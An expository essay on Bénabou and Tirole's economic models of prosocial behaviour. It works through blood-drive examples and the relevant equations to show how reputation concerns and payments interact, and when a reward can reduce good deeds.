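# Emotion and Social Norms as Terms in a Utility Function: The Bénabou and Tirole Framework

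## The problem and the tools needed to follow it

The Bénabou and Tirole framework is a group of economic models of why people make sacrifices that mainly benefit others. Roland Bénabou of Princeton University and Jean Tirole of the Toulouse School of Economics began with facts that simpler models explain poorly. People vote, volunteer and donate blood for little or no material return. Paying people should make them do more of these things, and often does, but sometimes they do less. For example, schoolchildren collecting for a charity brought in less money once they earned performance pay.

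People also behave differently when others cannot see what they do. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), the central paper of the group, Bénabou and Tirole cite the introduction of postal voting in Switzerland. Voting became easier, but neighbours could no longer see who had voted. Turnout did not rise overall, and it fell in small communes. They also note that anonymous gifts typically make up less than 1 percent of donations, although people admire them most.

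The best-known version of the puzzle concerns blood. Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that buying blood reduces both its quality and the quantity supplied. A donor who needs the money has a reason to hide a history of hepatitis, and at the time no practical test could detect the infection. The economist Robert Solow accepted the claim about quality in *Blood and Thunder*, his 1971 review of the book. The claim about quantity is stranger because it implies that payment drives away people who would have given for nothing.

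Titmuss relied on comparisons between countries, and the philosopher Peter Singer set out the figures when he defended Titmuss in *Altruism and Commerce* (1973). In England and Wales, where donors were unpaid, donations rose by 31 percent between 1961 and 1967. Over the same years, American blood banks that relied mainly on unpaid donors collected less, while those that mostly paid collected more. In New York, voluntary community donations fell from 20 percent of supplies in 1956 to 1 percent in 1966. Japan began paying donors in 1951 to supply American forces in Korea, and paid donors eventually provided 98 percent of its blood.

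Figures like these cannot establish the causal claim on their own. Solow pointed out that the British and American systems collected roughly the same amount, about three donations a year per hundred people. He guessed that causation ran the other way, and that buying spread in America because there were already too few volunteers. In the Japanese case, the date of the change is known, but a new source of demand appeared at the same time.

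Another economist, Kenneth Arrow, wanted "at least a minimum of theoretical analysis" of why a market in blood would reduce the altruism of giving it. Singer thought the donors had already explained why. One of them, a machine operator, had told Titmuss that you can't get blood from supermarkets. Singer concluded from this and similar replies that some people give because strangers depend on their good will, and that a market would destroy this motive. He may be right, but his answer gives no way to tell when payment will backfire and when it will work as usual. The United States nevertheless reorganised its blood supply along voluntary lines, and the sociologist Kieran Healy, in *Last Best Gifts*, credits Titmuss's book with prompting the change.

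Bénabou and Tirole developed their theory over two decades. In "Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation" (2003), a reward discourages because the person offering it knows something the recipient does not, such as that the task is dull. They had by then drafted the 2006 paper, in which a reward changes what onlookers learn about the person who takes it. "Identity, Morals, and Taboos" (2011) develops the case in which the onlooker is the person's own later self. "Laws and Norms" (2026), which replaces an October 2010 working paper, adds a lawmaker whose choice of incentives reveals something about society.

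### Why a fixed taste for giving is not enough

A utility function assigns a number to each of a person's options, with higher numbers for options she prefers. Some people give blood even though it takes an hour and pays nothing. A utility function that includes only money can't explain this, because someone who cared only about money would stay at home.

The obvious fix is to add a taste for giving. Suppose the act itself is worth v dollars to her, the payment is y dollars, and the cost of her time and discomfort is c dollars. Economists compare the marginal benefit of an act (what one more unit of it adds) with its marginal cost. For a single donation, this means she gives if v + y is at least c.

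If y rises, everyone who gave before still gives, and some people who were just short of the threshold may start. The number of donors therefore cannot fall, however v varies across the population. A fixed taste for giving explains why people give without payment, but it rules out Titmuss's second claim.

Bénabou and Tirole observe in a footnote that a payment would not reduce the total amount of blood in the bank even if donors cared about that total and held back when others gave more. If the total fell, blood would be scarcer, so each donor would have a stronger reason to give, and she would have the payment as well. More people would then give, which contradicts the assumption that the total fell.

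Some economists had more or less built into their models the assumption that v shrinks when y appears. Bénabou and Tirole object that this assumption does not explain where the crowding out comes from, and that it misses how crowding out depends on who can observe the act and the reward. The model needs a term that payment can reduce and that also responds to an audience. They propose observers' opinion of the donor.

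### A blood drive, worked through

Suppose a firm with 100 employees holds a blood drive in its lobby, where everyone can see who queues. Giving costs each person $8 in time and discomfort. The act itself is worth $10 to each of 20 keen employees, $6 to each of 30 moderate ones, and $2 to each of 50 reluctant ones. Each employee knows her own value, v, but her colleagues know only how many people of each kind work there. Economists call v her type, and it is private information because only she knows it.

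If nobody cared about appearances, only the 20 keen employees would give. But colleagues draw conclusions about how keen an employee is from whether she gives. Before the drive, they put the chance that a given employee is keen at 20 in 100. If they believe that the keen and the moderate give and the reluctant do not, they should raise that chance to 20 in 50 when they see her in the queue. This is Bayesian updating, which means revising the probability of each possibility in proportion to how well it accounts for what was observed.

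Her colleagues' best estimate of her v is the average v among people who did what she did. This average is a conditional expectation, written E[v | gives] or E[v | abstains]. Using it assumes that colleagues process information correctly. Bénabou and Tirole conceded in 2003 that people make mistakes in doing so, but defended the assumption by arguing that people cannot constantly fool themselves or others.

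Let each employee care about this estimate, at a rate of 50 cents for every dollar it rises. She now gives if

v + y + 0.5 × (E[v | gives] − E[v | abstains]) ≥ c.

This makes the drive a signalling game, in which a person with private information acts, others infer something from the act, and she cares what they infer. Her act is informative because someone who likes giving finds the same $8 cost easier to bear.

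There is a circularity here. What colleagues infer depends on who gives, and who gives depends on what colleagues infer. An equilibrium is a pair of choices and inferences that fit each other: everyone chooses what is best for her given the inferences, and the inferences are correct given the choices. One finds it by trying out a belief and checking whether it survives. With no payment, so that y is zero:

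| Colleagues believe that the donors are | Average v of donors | Average v of abstainers | Image reward for giving | Who then wants to give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the 20 keen employees | $10.00 | $3.50 | $3.25 | the keen and the moderate |
| the keen and the moderate | $7.60 | $2.00 | $2.80 | the keen and the moderate |

If colleagues believed that only the keen gave, giving would earn so much credit that the moderate would give too ($6 + $3.25 exceeds $8), so the belief in the upper row would be wrong. The belief in the lower row is consistent with the behavior it produces. Fifty people give, and 30 of them would not have given if the queue had been out of sight.

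Next, the organisers offer every donor a voucher that all employees value at $4. If no reluctant employee gave, any one of them could get $2 + $4 + $2.80 = $8.80 by giving, more than the $8 it costs. So some of them join, which lowers the average v of donors and therefore the image reward. This stops when 20 of the reluctant have joined. Donors then have an average v of $6, the image reward is $2, and a reluctant employee gets exactly $8 from giving, so she has no reason to change her decision.

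The voucher cuts the esteem that a donor earns from $2.80 to $2, but turnout still rises from 50 to 70. Concern for image alone therefore doesn't explain how payment could reduce donations, as Titmuss claimed. Bénabou and Tirole make a similar point about earlier signalling models, such as Douglas Bernheim's from 1994, in which people differ in a single hidden trait and higher pay still increases the rewarded behaviour. They add a second hidden trait, how much each person values money. A donor who collects the voucher may then be generous or may just value the voucher unusually highly, and her colleagues cannot tell which.

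### Putting a feeling into the function

The 50 cents in the example is an exchange rate, the amount of money an employee would give up for other people to think better of her. Given such a rate, esteem counts in her decision in the same way as the voucher or the lost hour.

In principle, a moderate employee's behaviour reveals the rate. When the queue is hidden, she gives only if the cost is $6 or less. When it is in the lobby, she gives at any cost up to $8.80, so being seen is worth $2.80 to her. To derive the 50-cent rate from this, a researcher must also know how far apart colleagues place donors and abstainers, here $5.60, and must assume that she likes the act itself just as much when people watch.

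Economists have added other feelings to utility functions in much the same way. In the regret theory that Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, the utility of a traveller who chose Italy over France is the value of her Italian holiday plus a term that depends on how it compares with the French one she gave up. The term is negative if the French holiday would have been better. If the term is always zero, her utility is just the value of the Italian holiday, as in the standard model without regret.

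Economists disagree about whether such terms describe anything felt. Klaus Wälde's *Emotion Research in Economics* (2016) traces how their outlook changed. In 1871, William Stanley Jevons saw economics as an attempt to calculate pleasure and pain. Later textbooks treat utility as a summary of choices, and Hal Varian warns in his graduate text against giving the function "any psychological interpretation". On that view, the $2.80 records that the employee gives in the lobby and would not give behind a screen. The number is the same whether she feels proud, dreads her colleagues' contempt or hopes that her manager is watching.

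Bénabou and Tirole present "a theory of prosocial behavior" and deliberately leave open why people value a reputation. Its value may be practical (a generous person makes a more attractive partner) or "purely affective", with people enjoying esteem or suffering shame for its own sake. The equations are the same in either case, so the framework can be read as a model of emotion but need not be. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a survey of utility functions for social behaviour, describes the 2006 function as an attempt to take account of altruism, motivated by social signalling. Wälde remarks of research on altruism and fairness generally that some feeling may be involved, but that the models are mainly about its effects on behaviour.

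The emotional reading still has some support. Jourdheuil and Petit (2015) review how economists have treated moral emotions and describe pride and gratitude as rewards that promote socially valued behaviour. They identify a "minimalist" approach, which models such emotions as given preferences that existing social norms activate, and argue for a broader one. The Bénabou and Tirole framework is only partly minimalist. It takes the taste for esteem as given, but not the norm, because how much credit a donor earns depends on who else gives.

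In their slides for the 2006 paper, Bénabou and Tirole quote a Red Cross appeal to volunteers: "Helping others feels good and makes you feel good about yourself." The first half corresponds to v, the value of the act itself. The second half corresponds to the image reward, because feeling good about yourself depends on what the act reveals about your character. A voucher can cast doubt on that even when nobody else is in the lobby.

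## The utility function, term by term

The blood drive needed only one hidden trait, how much a person values giving, and one exchange rate between esteem and money. In the 2006 paper, Bénabou and Tirole also let people differ in how much they value money, and let them care about two impressions at once. Each person chooses a contribution, a, to make this sum as large as possible:

(v_a + v_y y)a − C(a) + x[γ_a E(v_a | a, y) − γ_y E(v_y | a, y)]

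The contribution can be a yes-or-no act such as voting or giving blood, in which case a is 1 or 0, or a quantity such as hours of volunteering or the fuel efficiency of a car. C(a) is the utility she loses through the time and effort it takes. Her intrinsic valuation, v_a, is the utility she gets from each unit of the contribution for its own sake. The sponsor pays her y per unit, and v_y converts that payment into utility. If she is charged a fee instead, y is negative. Both v_a and v_y are private information, as v was in the blood drive.

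The part in square brackets, multiplied by x, is the image reward. E(v_a | a, y) is observers' best estimate of her v_a, given what she did and what it paid. E(v_y | a, y) is their estimate of how much she cares about money. The taste parameters γ_a and γ_y measure how much each estimate matters to her. Neither can be negative, so the minus sign in front of γ_y means she loses utility if people think she is greedy.

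Visibility, x, covers the chance that anyone notices what she did, the number of people who hear about it and how long the record lasts. Multiplying x by the taste parameters gives the image weights, μ_a = xγ_a and μ_y = xγ_y. If nobody notices, people go on thinking of her as average. Bénabou and Tirole leave that case out of the utility function because it adds the same amount whatever she chooses.

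A donor will value the payment less if she believes it comes out of the charity's budget, because it then takes money from a cause she cares about. Experimenters therefore usually tell subjects that payments come from a separate research fund.

The same function describes cash gifts if a is the number of dollars a donor gives and y is the perks she receives for each dollar, such as gala dinners and meetings with performers. If the sponsor matches her gift instead, her reward is more money for the cause. In that case v_y equals v_a, so wanting the reward is not a sign of greed.

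### Changing one parameter at a time

For a yes-or-no act with cost c, let D_a be the difference between the v_a that observers attribute to people who act and the v_a they attribute to people who abstain. Let D_y be the same difference for v_y. She acts if

v_a + v_y y − c + x(γ_a D_a − γ_y D_y) ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is her net gain from acting. The table shows how this gain changes when one parameter rises by one unit and observers' inferences stay the same.

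| Parameter that rises by one unit | Change in the net gain from acting |
|---|---|
| v_a | +1 |
| c | −1 |
| y | +v_y |
| v_y | +y |
| γ_a | +xD_a |
| γ_y | −xD_y |
| x | γ_aD_a − γ_yD_y |

Her taste for money has no effect on her choice when y is zero, so a greedy person and one who cares little about money behave alike in an unpaid drive if they have the same v_a. Greater visibility encourages someone who mainly wants to look generous, but if the act pays, it can discourage someone who mainly fears looking greedy. If the act costs money, people who do it tend to care less about money than people who don't. D_y is then negative, so a fear of looking greedy becomes a reason to act.

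When a is a quantity, she contributes up to the point where the marginal cost equals the marginal benefit. Bénabou and Tirole often use the cost ka²/2, so the marginal cost is ka. She then contributes (v_a + v_y y + r)/k, where r is the image reward from one more unit. With no pay (y = 0) and no audience (r = 0), someone with v_a = 6 and k = 2 contributes three units, or 1.5 if k doubles.

### Three people with the same generosity

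Suppose three employees, Nora, Paul and Ruth, are deciding whether to give blood. Utility is measured in points, and a dollar is worth one point to each of them (v_y = 1). For each of them, the act itself is worth six points and costs eight. They differ only in their image weights. Nora doesn't care what people think. Paul wants to look generous (γ_a = 0.5) but doesn't mind looking greedy. Ruth wants to look generous as much as Paul does, and also hates to look greedy (γ_y = 6).

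Let x be 0 when the queue is hidden and 1 when it is in the lobby. Suppose that colleagues estimate an unpaid donor's v_a to be five points higher than an abstainer's, and that they learn nothing about the donor's v_y. Now suppose that donors get a $3 voucher, which gives people another reason to turn up. The estimated difference in v_a shrinks to three points, and donors now seem to value a dollar half a point more than abstainers do. The entries are net gains from giving.

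| | Nobody watches, no pay | Colleagues watch, no pay | Colleagues watch, $3 voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora (γ_a = 0, γ_y = 0) | −2, abstains | −2, abstains | +1, gives |
| Paul (γ_a = 0.5, γ_y = 0) | −2, abstains | +0.5, gives | +2.5, gives |
| Ruth (γ_a = 0.5, γ_y = 6) | −2, abstains | +0.5, gives | −0.5, abstains |

The voucher is worth three points to Ruth, but it also takes one point off her reward for looking generous and another three for looking greedy. If the queue were hidden, she would give with the voucher, because her net gain would be 6 + 3 − 8 = 1. She would also give in public without the voucher, but not in public with it. In this example, the lobby has two donors with or without the voucher, because Nora gives instead of Ruth when it is offered.

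Paul's case shows the effect of intermediate values of x. Without pay, he needs two points of image reward to give. He would get 2.5 points if he were certain to be seen, so he gives if the chance that someone sees him is at least 80 percent.

A researcher who watched the unpaid queue might conclude that Paul and Ruth are more generous than Nora, although all three have the same v_a. Hiding the choices would avoid this mistake, but people in an experiment often suspect that someone is looking. *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2024) finds that image-seeking inflates giving above people's true preferences by an amount that depends on how the researcher asks. A single direct choice inflates giving more than a list of choices at different prices when image concerns are weak, but less when they are strong. No single correction will therefore recover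 v_a from choices that others can see.

### What v_a contains, and where the warm glow belongs

Bénabou and Tirole split v_a into two parts:

v_a = u_a + w_a/n^κ

Here u_a is the joy of giving, the value she places on making the contribution herself. The term w_a is her concern for the public good her contribution helps produce. The group has n members, and κ measures congestion, or how thinly the benefit of one contribution spreads as the group grows.

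For example, suppose that a resident of a town of 10,000 people would gain 1,000 points from cleaner air if everyone gave up one car trip a week. If κ is 1, so that only the average number of trips matters, giving up her own trip gains her a tenth of a point from cleaner air. In large groups, then, v_a is almost entirely u_a unless congestion is absent. Bénabou and Tirole allow u_a to come from several sources, including empathy, a wish to return kindness, and the Kantian habit of judging an act as if everyone would do the same. Their results don't depend on the source, only on people differing in v_a and wanting others, or themselves, to believe it is high.

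Economists usually call the pleasure of giving a "warm glow", a term they associate with James Andreoni. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* explains why he needed the idea. If people cared only about the total supply of a public good, a donor taxed one dollar to pay for it would give one dollar less. Empirical studies did not find this. In 1990 Andreoni proposed a utility function that counts a person's own gift separately from the total, so a dollar she gives is no longer equivalent to a dollar the government takes.

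Bénabou and Tirole tentatively suggest that the image reward for looking generous fits the idea of a warm glow better than u_a does. They take the warm glow to mean social approval and feeling good about oneself, which both depend on what the gift reveals about the giver. Their larger objection is to the usual division between "pure" altruists, who care about the cause, and "impure" ones, who get something out of giving. The impure category mixes a fixed taste with a reward that other people's behaviour can change.

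In the blood drive, the voucher reduced the esteem that a keen employee earned but left her own valuation unchanged. A charity that assumes all warm glow is fixed will overlook this loss and expect its donors to feel as good about a paid gift as about an unpaid one. The fixed taste, u_a, still belongs in the utility function because someone can enjoy helping a neighbour without thinking about what it reveals about her.

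### Which feelings go with which term

Most of the feelings that Bénabou and Tirole name, including esteem and shame, belong to the image reward. They also write of codes of honour that work through shame or glory. For yes-or-no acts, they define honour as the average v_a of those who act minus the population mean, and stigma as the population mean minus the average v_a of those who abstain. Honour and stigma are therefore observers' judgements, which may lead a person to feel esteem or shame.

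Pride and guilt come in when the observer is the person herself, looking back on what she did. A footnote to the 2006 paper mentions the pride or guilt people feel when they see themselves as generous or selfish. In "Laws and Norms" (2026), Tirole and Bénabou instead use pride and shame as the private counterparts of honour and stigma. Empathy belongs in u_a instead because it is a feeling about the person who needs help, and it would be just as strong if nobody, including the donor, ever drew a conclusion about the donor's character.

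A good reputation has practical uses besides attracting a partner. Employers prefer people with a strong work ethic, and people are more likely to choose a friend or leader who seems generous. Even a good opinion of oneself can be useful, because it can help a person persevere with a long-term relationship. How large γ_a should be in a particular case depends partly on whether people value esteem for itself or for these benefits. An audience of strangers whom a person will never meet again should hardly affect her if she values esteem only as a means to better partners, but it may matter quite a lot if she enjoys esteem for itself.

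### The assumptions, tried on hard cases

*Image payoffs are linear.* Each further point of perceived generosity is worth as much as the last. This makes esteem zero-sum, because observers who reason correctly can't think everyone better than average. In the unpaid blood drive, colleagues judged the generosity of the 50 donors to be $2.80 above the workforce average of $4.80, and that of the 50 abstainers to be $2.80 below it. Each dollar of esteem was worth 50 cents, so each donor gained $1.40 and each abstainer lost $1.40, for a total of zero.

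Bénabou and Tirole argue that assuming linear payoffs loses little generality. If observers reward a curved function of v_a, one can rescale the trait to make the payoff linear. This doesn't work if the payoff is a curved function of observers' estimate of the trait. In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022) put money values on public recognition in experiments on exercise and charitable behaviour, and found large gains for high performers and large losses for low performers. The 2026 paper cites their estimates as evidence of concave image payoffs, where each rise in reputation adds less than the one before. Esteem is then a negative-sum game. If a fall below the average hurt twice as much as an equal rise pleased, the blood drive would cost the workforce $70 in esteem overall. Individual choices would still follow the same logic, but publicity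 would be harder to defend as a harmless way to encourage giving.

*Image weights are unrelated to type.* In the basic version of the model, everyone has the same weights. In the fuller version, weights vary but do not depend on v_a or v_y. Bénabou and Tirole say they assume this for tractability. The assumption is more restrictive than linearity. In *Measuring Image Concerns*, Henry and Sonntag devised an experimental game to measure how much people care what others think. About a third of their subjects appeared not to care at all, and another third cared strongly. Those who cared more also tended to be less cooperative.

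Cooperation is not the same thing as v_a, but if image-conscious people are also less generous, an audience will attract donors with a lower v_a than the model predicts, and a good deed done in public will earn less credit. In a related model, Paul Seabright assumed the opposite, that better types care more about their reputation. Bénabou and Tirole report that this link alone can make total participation higher with no reward than with a small one.

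The weights also depend on who is watching. Henry and Sonntag found that members of ethnic minorities were more concerned about their image, particularly when the observer came from another group. Bénabou and Tirole mention that people volunteer more readily when a friend, colleague or relative asks them. A single γ_a for each person averages over these audiences.

Bénabou and Tirole treat greed as a fault. They write that "'greedy' is no compliment", because people avoid a money-minded friend, spouse or official when they can't monitor everything that person does. But v_y measures only how much another dollar is worth to someone, and a dollar is worth more to the poor. A donor who needs the voucher for her bus fare has a high v_y without being greedy, and her colleagues may sympathise with her. Bénabou and Tirole come close to this point in noting that a low v_y can signal wealth, which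 people also like to display. The function doesn't distinguish a fear of looking greedy from a fear of looking poor. This matters little, because all their results except one, about small rewards, hold when γ_y is zero.

When a gift is anonymous, x is zero, so the image reward disappears and a person gives only if v_a and any payment cover the cost. In the unpaid blood drive, a secret donor would have to be one of the keen employees, who value giving at $10, whereas donors in the lobby valued it at $7.60 on average. Anyone who learned of the secret gift would therefore be right to admire it more. The donor's choice to keep it secret is harder to explain, because if everyone had the same positive γ_a, no donor would give up the esteem that comes from being seen. The model can account for anonymous donors only if some people care very little about what others think, or if the opinion they care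 about is their own.

*The boaster.* Boasting raises x. With identical weights it could only help, because everyone would already know how much the boaster cared about image. Now suppose that half the workforce doesn't care about image and the other half cares so much that they would all give blood whatever their v. Without a voucher, the donors are ten keen employees from the indifferent half and all 50 from the image-driven half, and their average v is $5.67. A donor who boasts reveals that she is image-driven, so her colleagues' estimate of her v falls to $4.80, the average for the whole workforce and their estimate before she gave. An image-driven donor therefore does better to stay quiet and hope that somebody else mentions her donation. Bénabou and Tirole describe modesty in much these terms.

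The function includes a penalty for seeming greedy but none for seeming vain, so boasting hurts a person only by weakening the evidence that she is generous. If people also dislike vanity itself, as many surely do, boasting hurts her more than the model implies.

The function also requires *a* to measure conduct on a single scale from less good to better. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* points out that some choices have no such scale. Someone choosing between an equal division among three people and an unequal one with a larger total is not deciding how much to participate, and observers may disagree about which choice is the generous one.

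### The version of 2026

In "Laws and Norms", Tirole and Bénabou use a shorter function for yes-or-no acts:

U = (ve − c + y)a + εā + μ(E[v | a, y] − v̄)

The externality, ε, is the benefit that each act brings to others. The share of people who act is ā, so a person gains εā from everyone's conduct combined. Her own act is too small to affect this term, so it plays no part in her choice, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding what to subsidise. The last term measures her reputation relative to the population mean, v̄. It is zero for someone whom observers consider average, and it sums to zero across the population.

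This model leaves out the second hidden trait. Everyone values a dollar equally and has the same image weight μ, and nobody worries about looking greedy. The second half of the 2006 paper mostly makes the same simplification, and the blood drive in the lobby was an example, with e = 1 and μ = 0.5. With this simplification, observers no longer have to ask whether a paid donor is generous or just fond of money, so the model can't produce the overjustification effect or net crowding out. Ruth would behave exactly like Paul. Tirole and Bénabou accept this limitation to concentrate on how a lawmaker should set incentives and what those incentives reveal.

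The main addition is e, which links a person's motivation to how much good the act does. It is a weighted average of the externality and 1:

e = gε + (1 − g)

The weight g, which is γ in the paper, lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the 2006 taste parameters. Suppose v is 2, and ε is 1 for recycling and 9 for staying at home during an epidemic. If g is zero, both acts are worth two points to her. If g is one half, recycling is still worth two points, but staying at home is worth ten.

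In the 2006 split of v_a, concern for the public good fades as the group grows, because one person's contribution makes little difference to the total. In the 2026 version, someone can feel a duty to do her part in proportion to what is at stake, even in a country of millions. Bénabou and Tirole compare this to the Kantian test of what she could will everyone to do. In a footnote, they assign the warm glow to v(1 − g), the part of her motivation that does not respond to the stakes. This makes it a fixed taste, whereas in 2006 they thought the image reward was the better match. An experiment that reports a "warm glow" may therefore have found either a fixed taste or an image reward, and only the image reward should change with the audience.

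The stakes may also affect the image weight. A person who learns that carbon emissions do more harm than she thought may drive less for that reason alone. If her neighbours have learned the same thing, they may also watch each other's driving more closely and judge it more harshly. In the formula, a larger ε then raises both e and μ.

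## Why a reward can spoil a good deed

Ruth stopped giving blood when the voucher arrived because her colleagues then thought her less generous and greedier. That example assumed how far their opinion of her would shift. Bénabou and Tirole derive the shift from what observers can and cannot see, then work out when it is large enough to reduce the total amount of good conduct, as Titmuss thought payment could.

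### What a paid act reveals

Suppose that people choose how many hours to volunteer. As before, each person carries on until the marginal cost, C′(a), equals the marginal benefit, which includes the image reward from one more hour, r:

C′(a) = v_a + v_y y + r

Observers who know her hours can work out the marginal cost, and so the sum of her three motives, but not how much each one contributes. If everyone has the same image weights, r is the same for everyone, and observers can subtract it to get her direct motivation, v_a + v_y y.

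When the work is unpaid, y is zero and her direct motivation is just v_a, so observers learn exactly how generous she is. Now suppose the pay is five per unit and her direct motivation is ten points above average. She may be ten points more generous than average, or she may have average generosity and a v_y two points above average, since each point of v_y adds five to the total. Many other combinations would give the same total. Observers therefore face a signal extraction problem, in which they must infer one hidden quantity from an observation that mixes several.

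The sensible way to split the ten points depends on how much people differ in each trait. If they differ greatly in generosity and hardly at all in their taste for money, an unusually large contribution is probably a sign of unusual generosity. Bénabou and Tirole assume that both traits follow normal distributions (bell curves), which gives a simple rule. When the traits are unrelated, observers credit this share of the ten points to generosity:

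ρ(y) = 1/(1 + θ²y²)

The noise ratio, θ, is the standard deviation of v_y divided by that of v_a. Suppose θ is 0.2 and her direct motivation is ten points above average at every payment level. If the work is unpaid, ρ is 1 and observers attribute all ten points to generosity. At a payment of five, ρ is one half, so they attribute five points to generosity. They attribute the other five to money and conclude that her v_y is one point above average. At a payment of ten, they attribute only two points to generosity.

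Observers credit good motives less when a reward could explain the act, which psychologists call the overjustification effect. The formula also predicts how much less. Because y enters as a square, charging people to do good makes their motives as hard to judge as paying them the same amount does. A fine for not contributing has the same effect as a payment for contributing, so the threat of a fine also takes some credit away from people who would have behaved well without it.

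The formula may also explain why charities thank donors with mugs and umbrellas. These gifts are cheap compared with the donation, which keeps y low, and their value varies little from person to person, which keeps θ low. Observers are therefore unlikely to suspect that someone donated $100 to get an umbrella.

### The supply of good deeds

With the cost ka²/2, and so a marginal cost of ka, one more unit of contribution raises observers' estimate of a person's direct motivation by k, and their estimate of her v_a by kρ(y). She values that at kμ_aρ(y), which is her image reward, r, if she doesn't mind looking greedy (μ_y = 0). Putting this into the first equation and dividing by k gives

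a = (v_a + v_y y)/k + μ_a ρ(y)

The image reward is the same for everyone, as observers assumed when they subtracted it, so people's choices are consistent with observers' inferences. Proposition 1 of the 2006 paper shows that this is the only equilibrium in which reputation changes smoothly with the size of the contribution.

Averaging over the population gives the average contribution, or supply:

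(mean v_a + mean v_y × y)/k + μ_a/(1 + θ²y²)

As the payment rises, the non-image part of the motivation to do a good deed grows linearly, while the image part shrinks. The supply of good deeds falls wherever the image part shrinks faster than the rest grows.

Bénabou and Tirole illustrate this with k = 1, a mean v_a of 4, a mean v_y of 3 and θ = 0.2. Supply is then 4 + 3y + μ_a/(1 + 0.04y²), where μ_a is the image weight. In the table, μ_a is 36.

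| Payment, y | Part due to v_a and pay | Share credited to generosity, ρ | Part due to image | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 36.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.96 | 34.6 | 41.6 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.74 | 26.5 | 39.5 |
| 6 | 22 | 0.41 | 14.8 | 36.8 |
| 10 | 34 | 0.20 | 7.2 | 41.2 |

A very small payment does not reduce supply here because ρ hardly changes at first. Supply peaks at a payment of about 1.2, then falls until the payment reaches about 5.9. Any payment between 2.7 and 9.3 produces less supply than no payment. Above that range, supply is higher than with no payment, but by then most of the image motive has gone and people contribute mainly for the money.

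The averages don't show how the mix of contributors changes. When the payment rises from zero to six, a person whose taste for money is v_y gains 6v_y in motivation from the money but loses about 21 from the image reward. She therefore contributes less if her v_y is below about 3.5, as it is for someone with the average value of 3, and more if it is above that.

A higher payment need not reduce supply. In this example, each extra unit of payment directly adds 3 to supply. The image loss per extra unit is largest at a payment of about 2.9, where it is 0.13 times the image weight μ_a. Supply therefore falls over some range only if 0.13μ_a exceeds 3, which requires μ_a above about 23. For any values of the other parameters, the threshold is roughly 1.54 × mean v_y/(kθ). At μ_a = 25, paying more reduces supply only for payments between about 2.0 and 3.9. At μ_a = 44, the range is 0.9 to 6.7.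 Proposition 2 states that, for unrelated traits in general, some range of payments is counterproductive if the image weight is large enough.

The same payment can therefore have opposite effects on two groups that differ only in how much they care about their image. A payment of six raises supply from 24 to about 30 if μ_a is 20, but cuts it from 40 to about 37 if μ_a is 36. Payment is most likely to put off the people whose desire for admiration leads them to do the most for free. Bénabou and Tirole explain the different responses of women and men in one blood-donor experiment this way. A difference in average generosity would not produce the same pattern, because a higher mean v_a raises the whole curve without changing its shape.

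The threshold of 23 doesn't depend on the mean v_a, so image's share of unpaid contributions is a poor guide to how demanding the threshold is. At the threshold, image would account for 23 of the 27 units that the average person contributes unpaid if the mean v_a is 4, but for just over a third of unpaid contributions if the mean is 40. Bénabou and Tirole chose the numbers to draw a curve, not to match data. The curve proves that sensible people with stable tastes can respond to higher pay by doing less, but it doesn't show how often they do.

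### Who arrives and who leaves

For a yes-or-no act, we can make the same argument with a chart, without assuming bell curves. The chart plots each person's generosity, v_a, on the horizontal axis and her taste for money, v_y, on the vertical axis. When the act is unpaid, taste for money makes no difference, so a vertical line separates the people who act, on the right, from those who abstain, on the left.

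A payment pivots this line to the left around the point where v_y is zero. Someone with no interest in money doesn't respond to pay, while someone who loves money needs much less generosity than before. If observers' opinions stayed fixed, the payment would draw in everyone between the old line and the new one, and nobody would leave.

People who start giving because of a reward are less generous than those who were already giving, and they care more about money than average. Observers revise their opinions to match. When the choice is simply whether to give, the reward may not reduce the credit people get for generosity, because it also draws the most generous people out of the group that abstains. Both groups then seem less generous, and the gap between them can shrink or grow. But the reward always makes people who give seem fonder of money and people who abstain seem less fond of it.

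If the image reward falls on balance, the tilted line shifts to the right. Some people whom the payment would have attracted now stay away. More importantly, the shifted line leaves out some of the original givers near the bottom of the chart, who were only just generous enough to act and get little from the money. The act therefore gains people who like money but loses some who care little about it, and whether total participation rises depends on which group is larger. Bénabou and Tirole note that William Upton reported this pattern among blood donors in 1973.

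*Social Norms Offer Explanation for Inconsistent Effects of Incentives on Prosocial Behavior* (2021) applies the model to blood donation and simulates choices across a similar map. It attributes crowding out to people's dislike of looking extrinsically motivated, which offsets the value of the reward. The table above shows the other route to crowding out. Nobody there minds looking greedy, but supply still falls because a paid contribution earns less credit for generosity.

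### When a small payment is worse than none

If people do mind looking greedy, even a tiny payment can be harmful. The formula for supply then has another term, −μ_y χ(y), where

χ(y) = θ²y/(1 + θ²y²)

A larger contribution lowers observers' estimate of a person's taste for money if the act costs money, leaves it unchanged if the act is unpaid, and raises it if the act pays. When a reward turns an act that costs money into one that pays, contributing therefore changes from evidence that a person cares little about money to evidence that she cares a lot. Bénabou and Tirole call this signal reversal.

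At a payment of zero, one more unit of payment changes supply by

mean v_y/k − μ_y θ²

A small payment can sharply reduce contributions. In another of the paper's illustrations, k = 1, the mean v_a is 3, the mean v_y is 1, both image weights equal 1, and θ = 3. Unpaid supply is 4, and its slope at zero payment is 1 − 9 = −8. A payment of 0.2 cuts supply to 2.6. Charging people 0.2 for the chance to contribute raises supply to 4.9. A payment must exceed about 1.6 to raise supply above its unpaid level.

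Even a trivial sum can be revealing here because θ is large, meaning that people differ three times as much in their taste for money as in their feeling for this particular cause. A small payment then considerably increases the contributions of those who care most about money, and observers have little reason to attribute a large contribution to generosity, which varies little by comparison. With θ = 10, any μ_y above 0.01 would make the first penny counterproductive. With θ = 0.2 and a mean v_y of 3, as in the earlier table, μ_y would have to be above 75.

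In Proposition 3, as θ grows without bound, the slope of supply at zero payment becomes infinitely steep, so supply drops abruptly when payment begins. Bénabou and Tirole attribute the effect's infinite size to a cost function they chose for convenience, but they find a similar drop when the act is a yes-or-no choice. The result doesn't require the task to help anyone, since μ_a can be zero, so it could apply to a small payment for solving puzzles.

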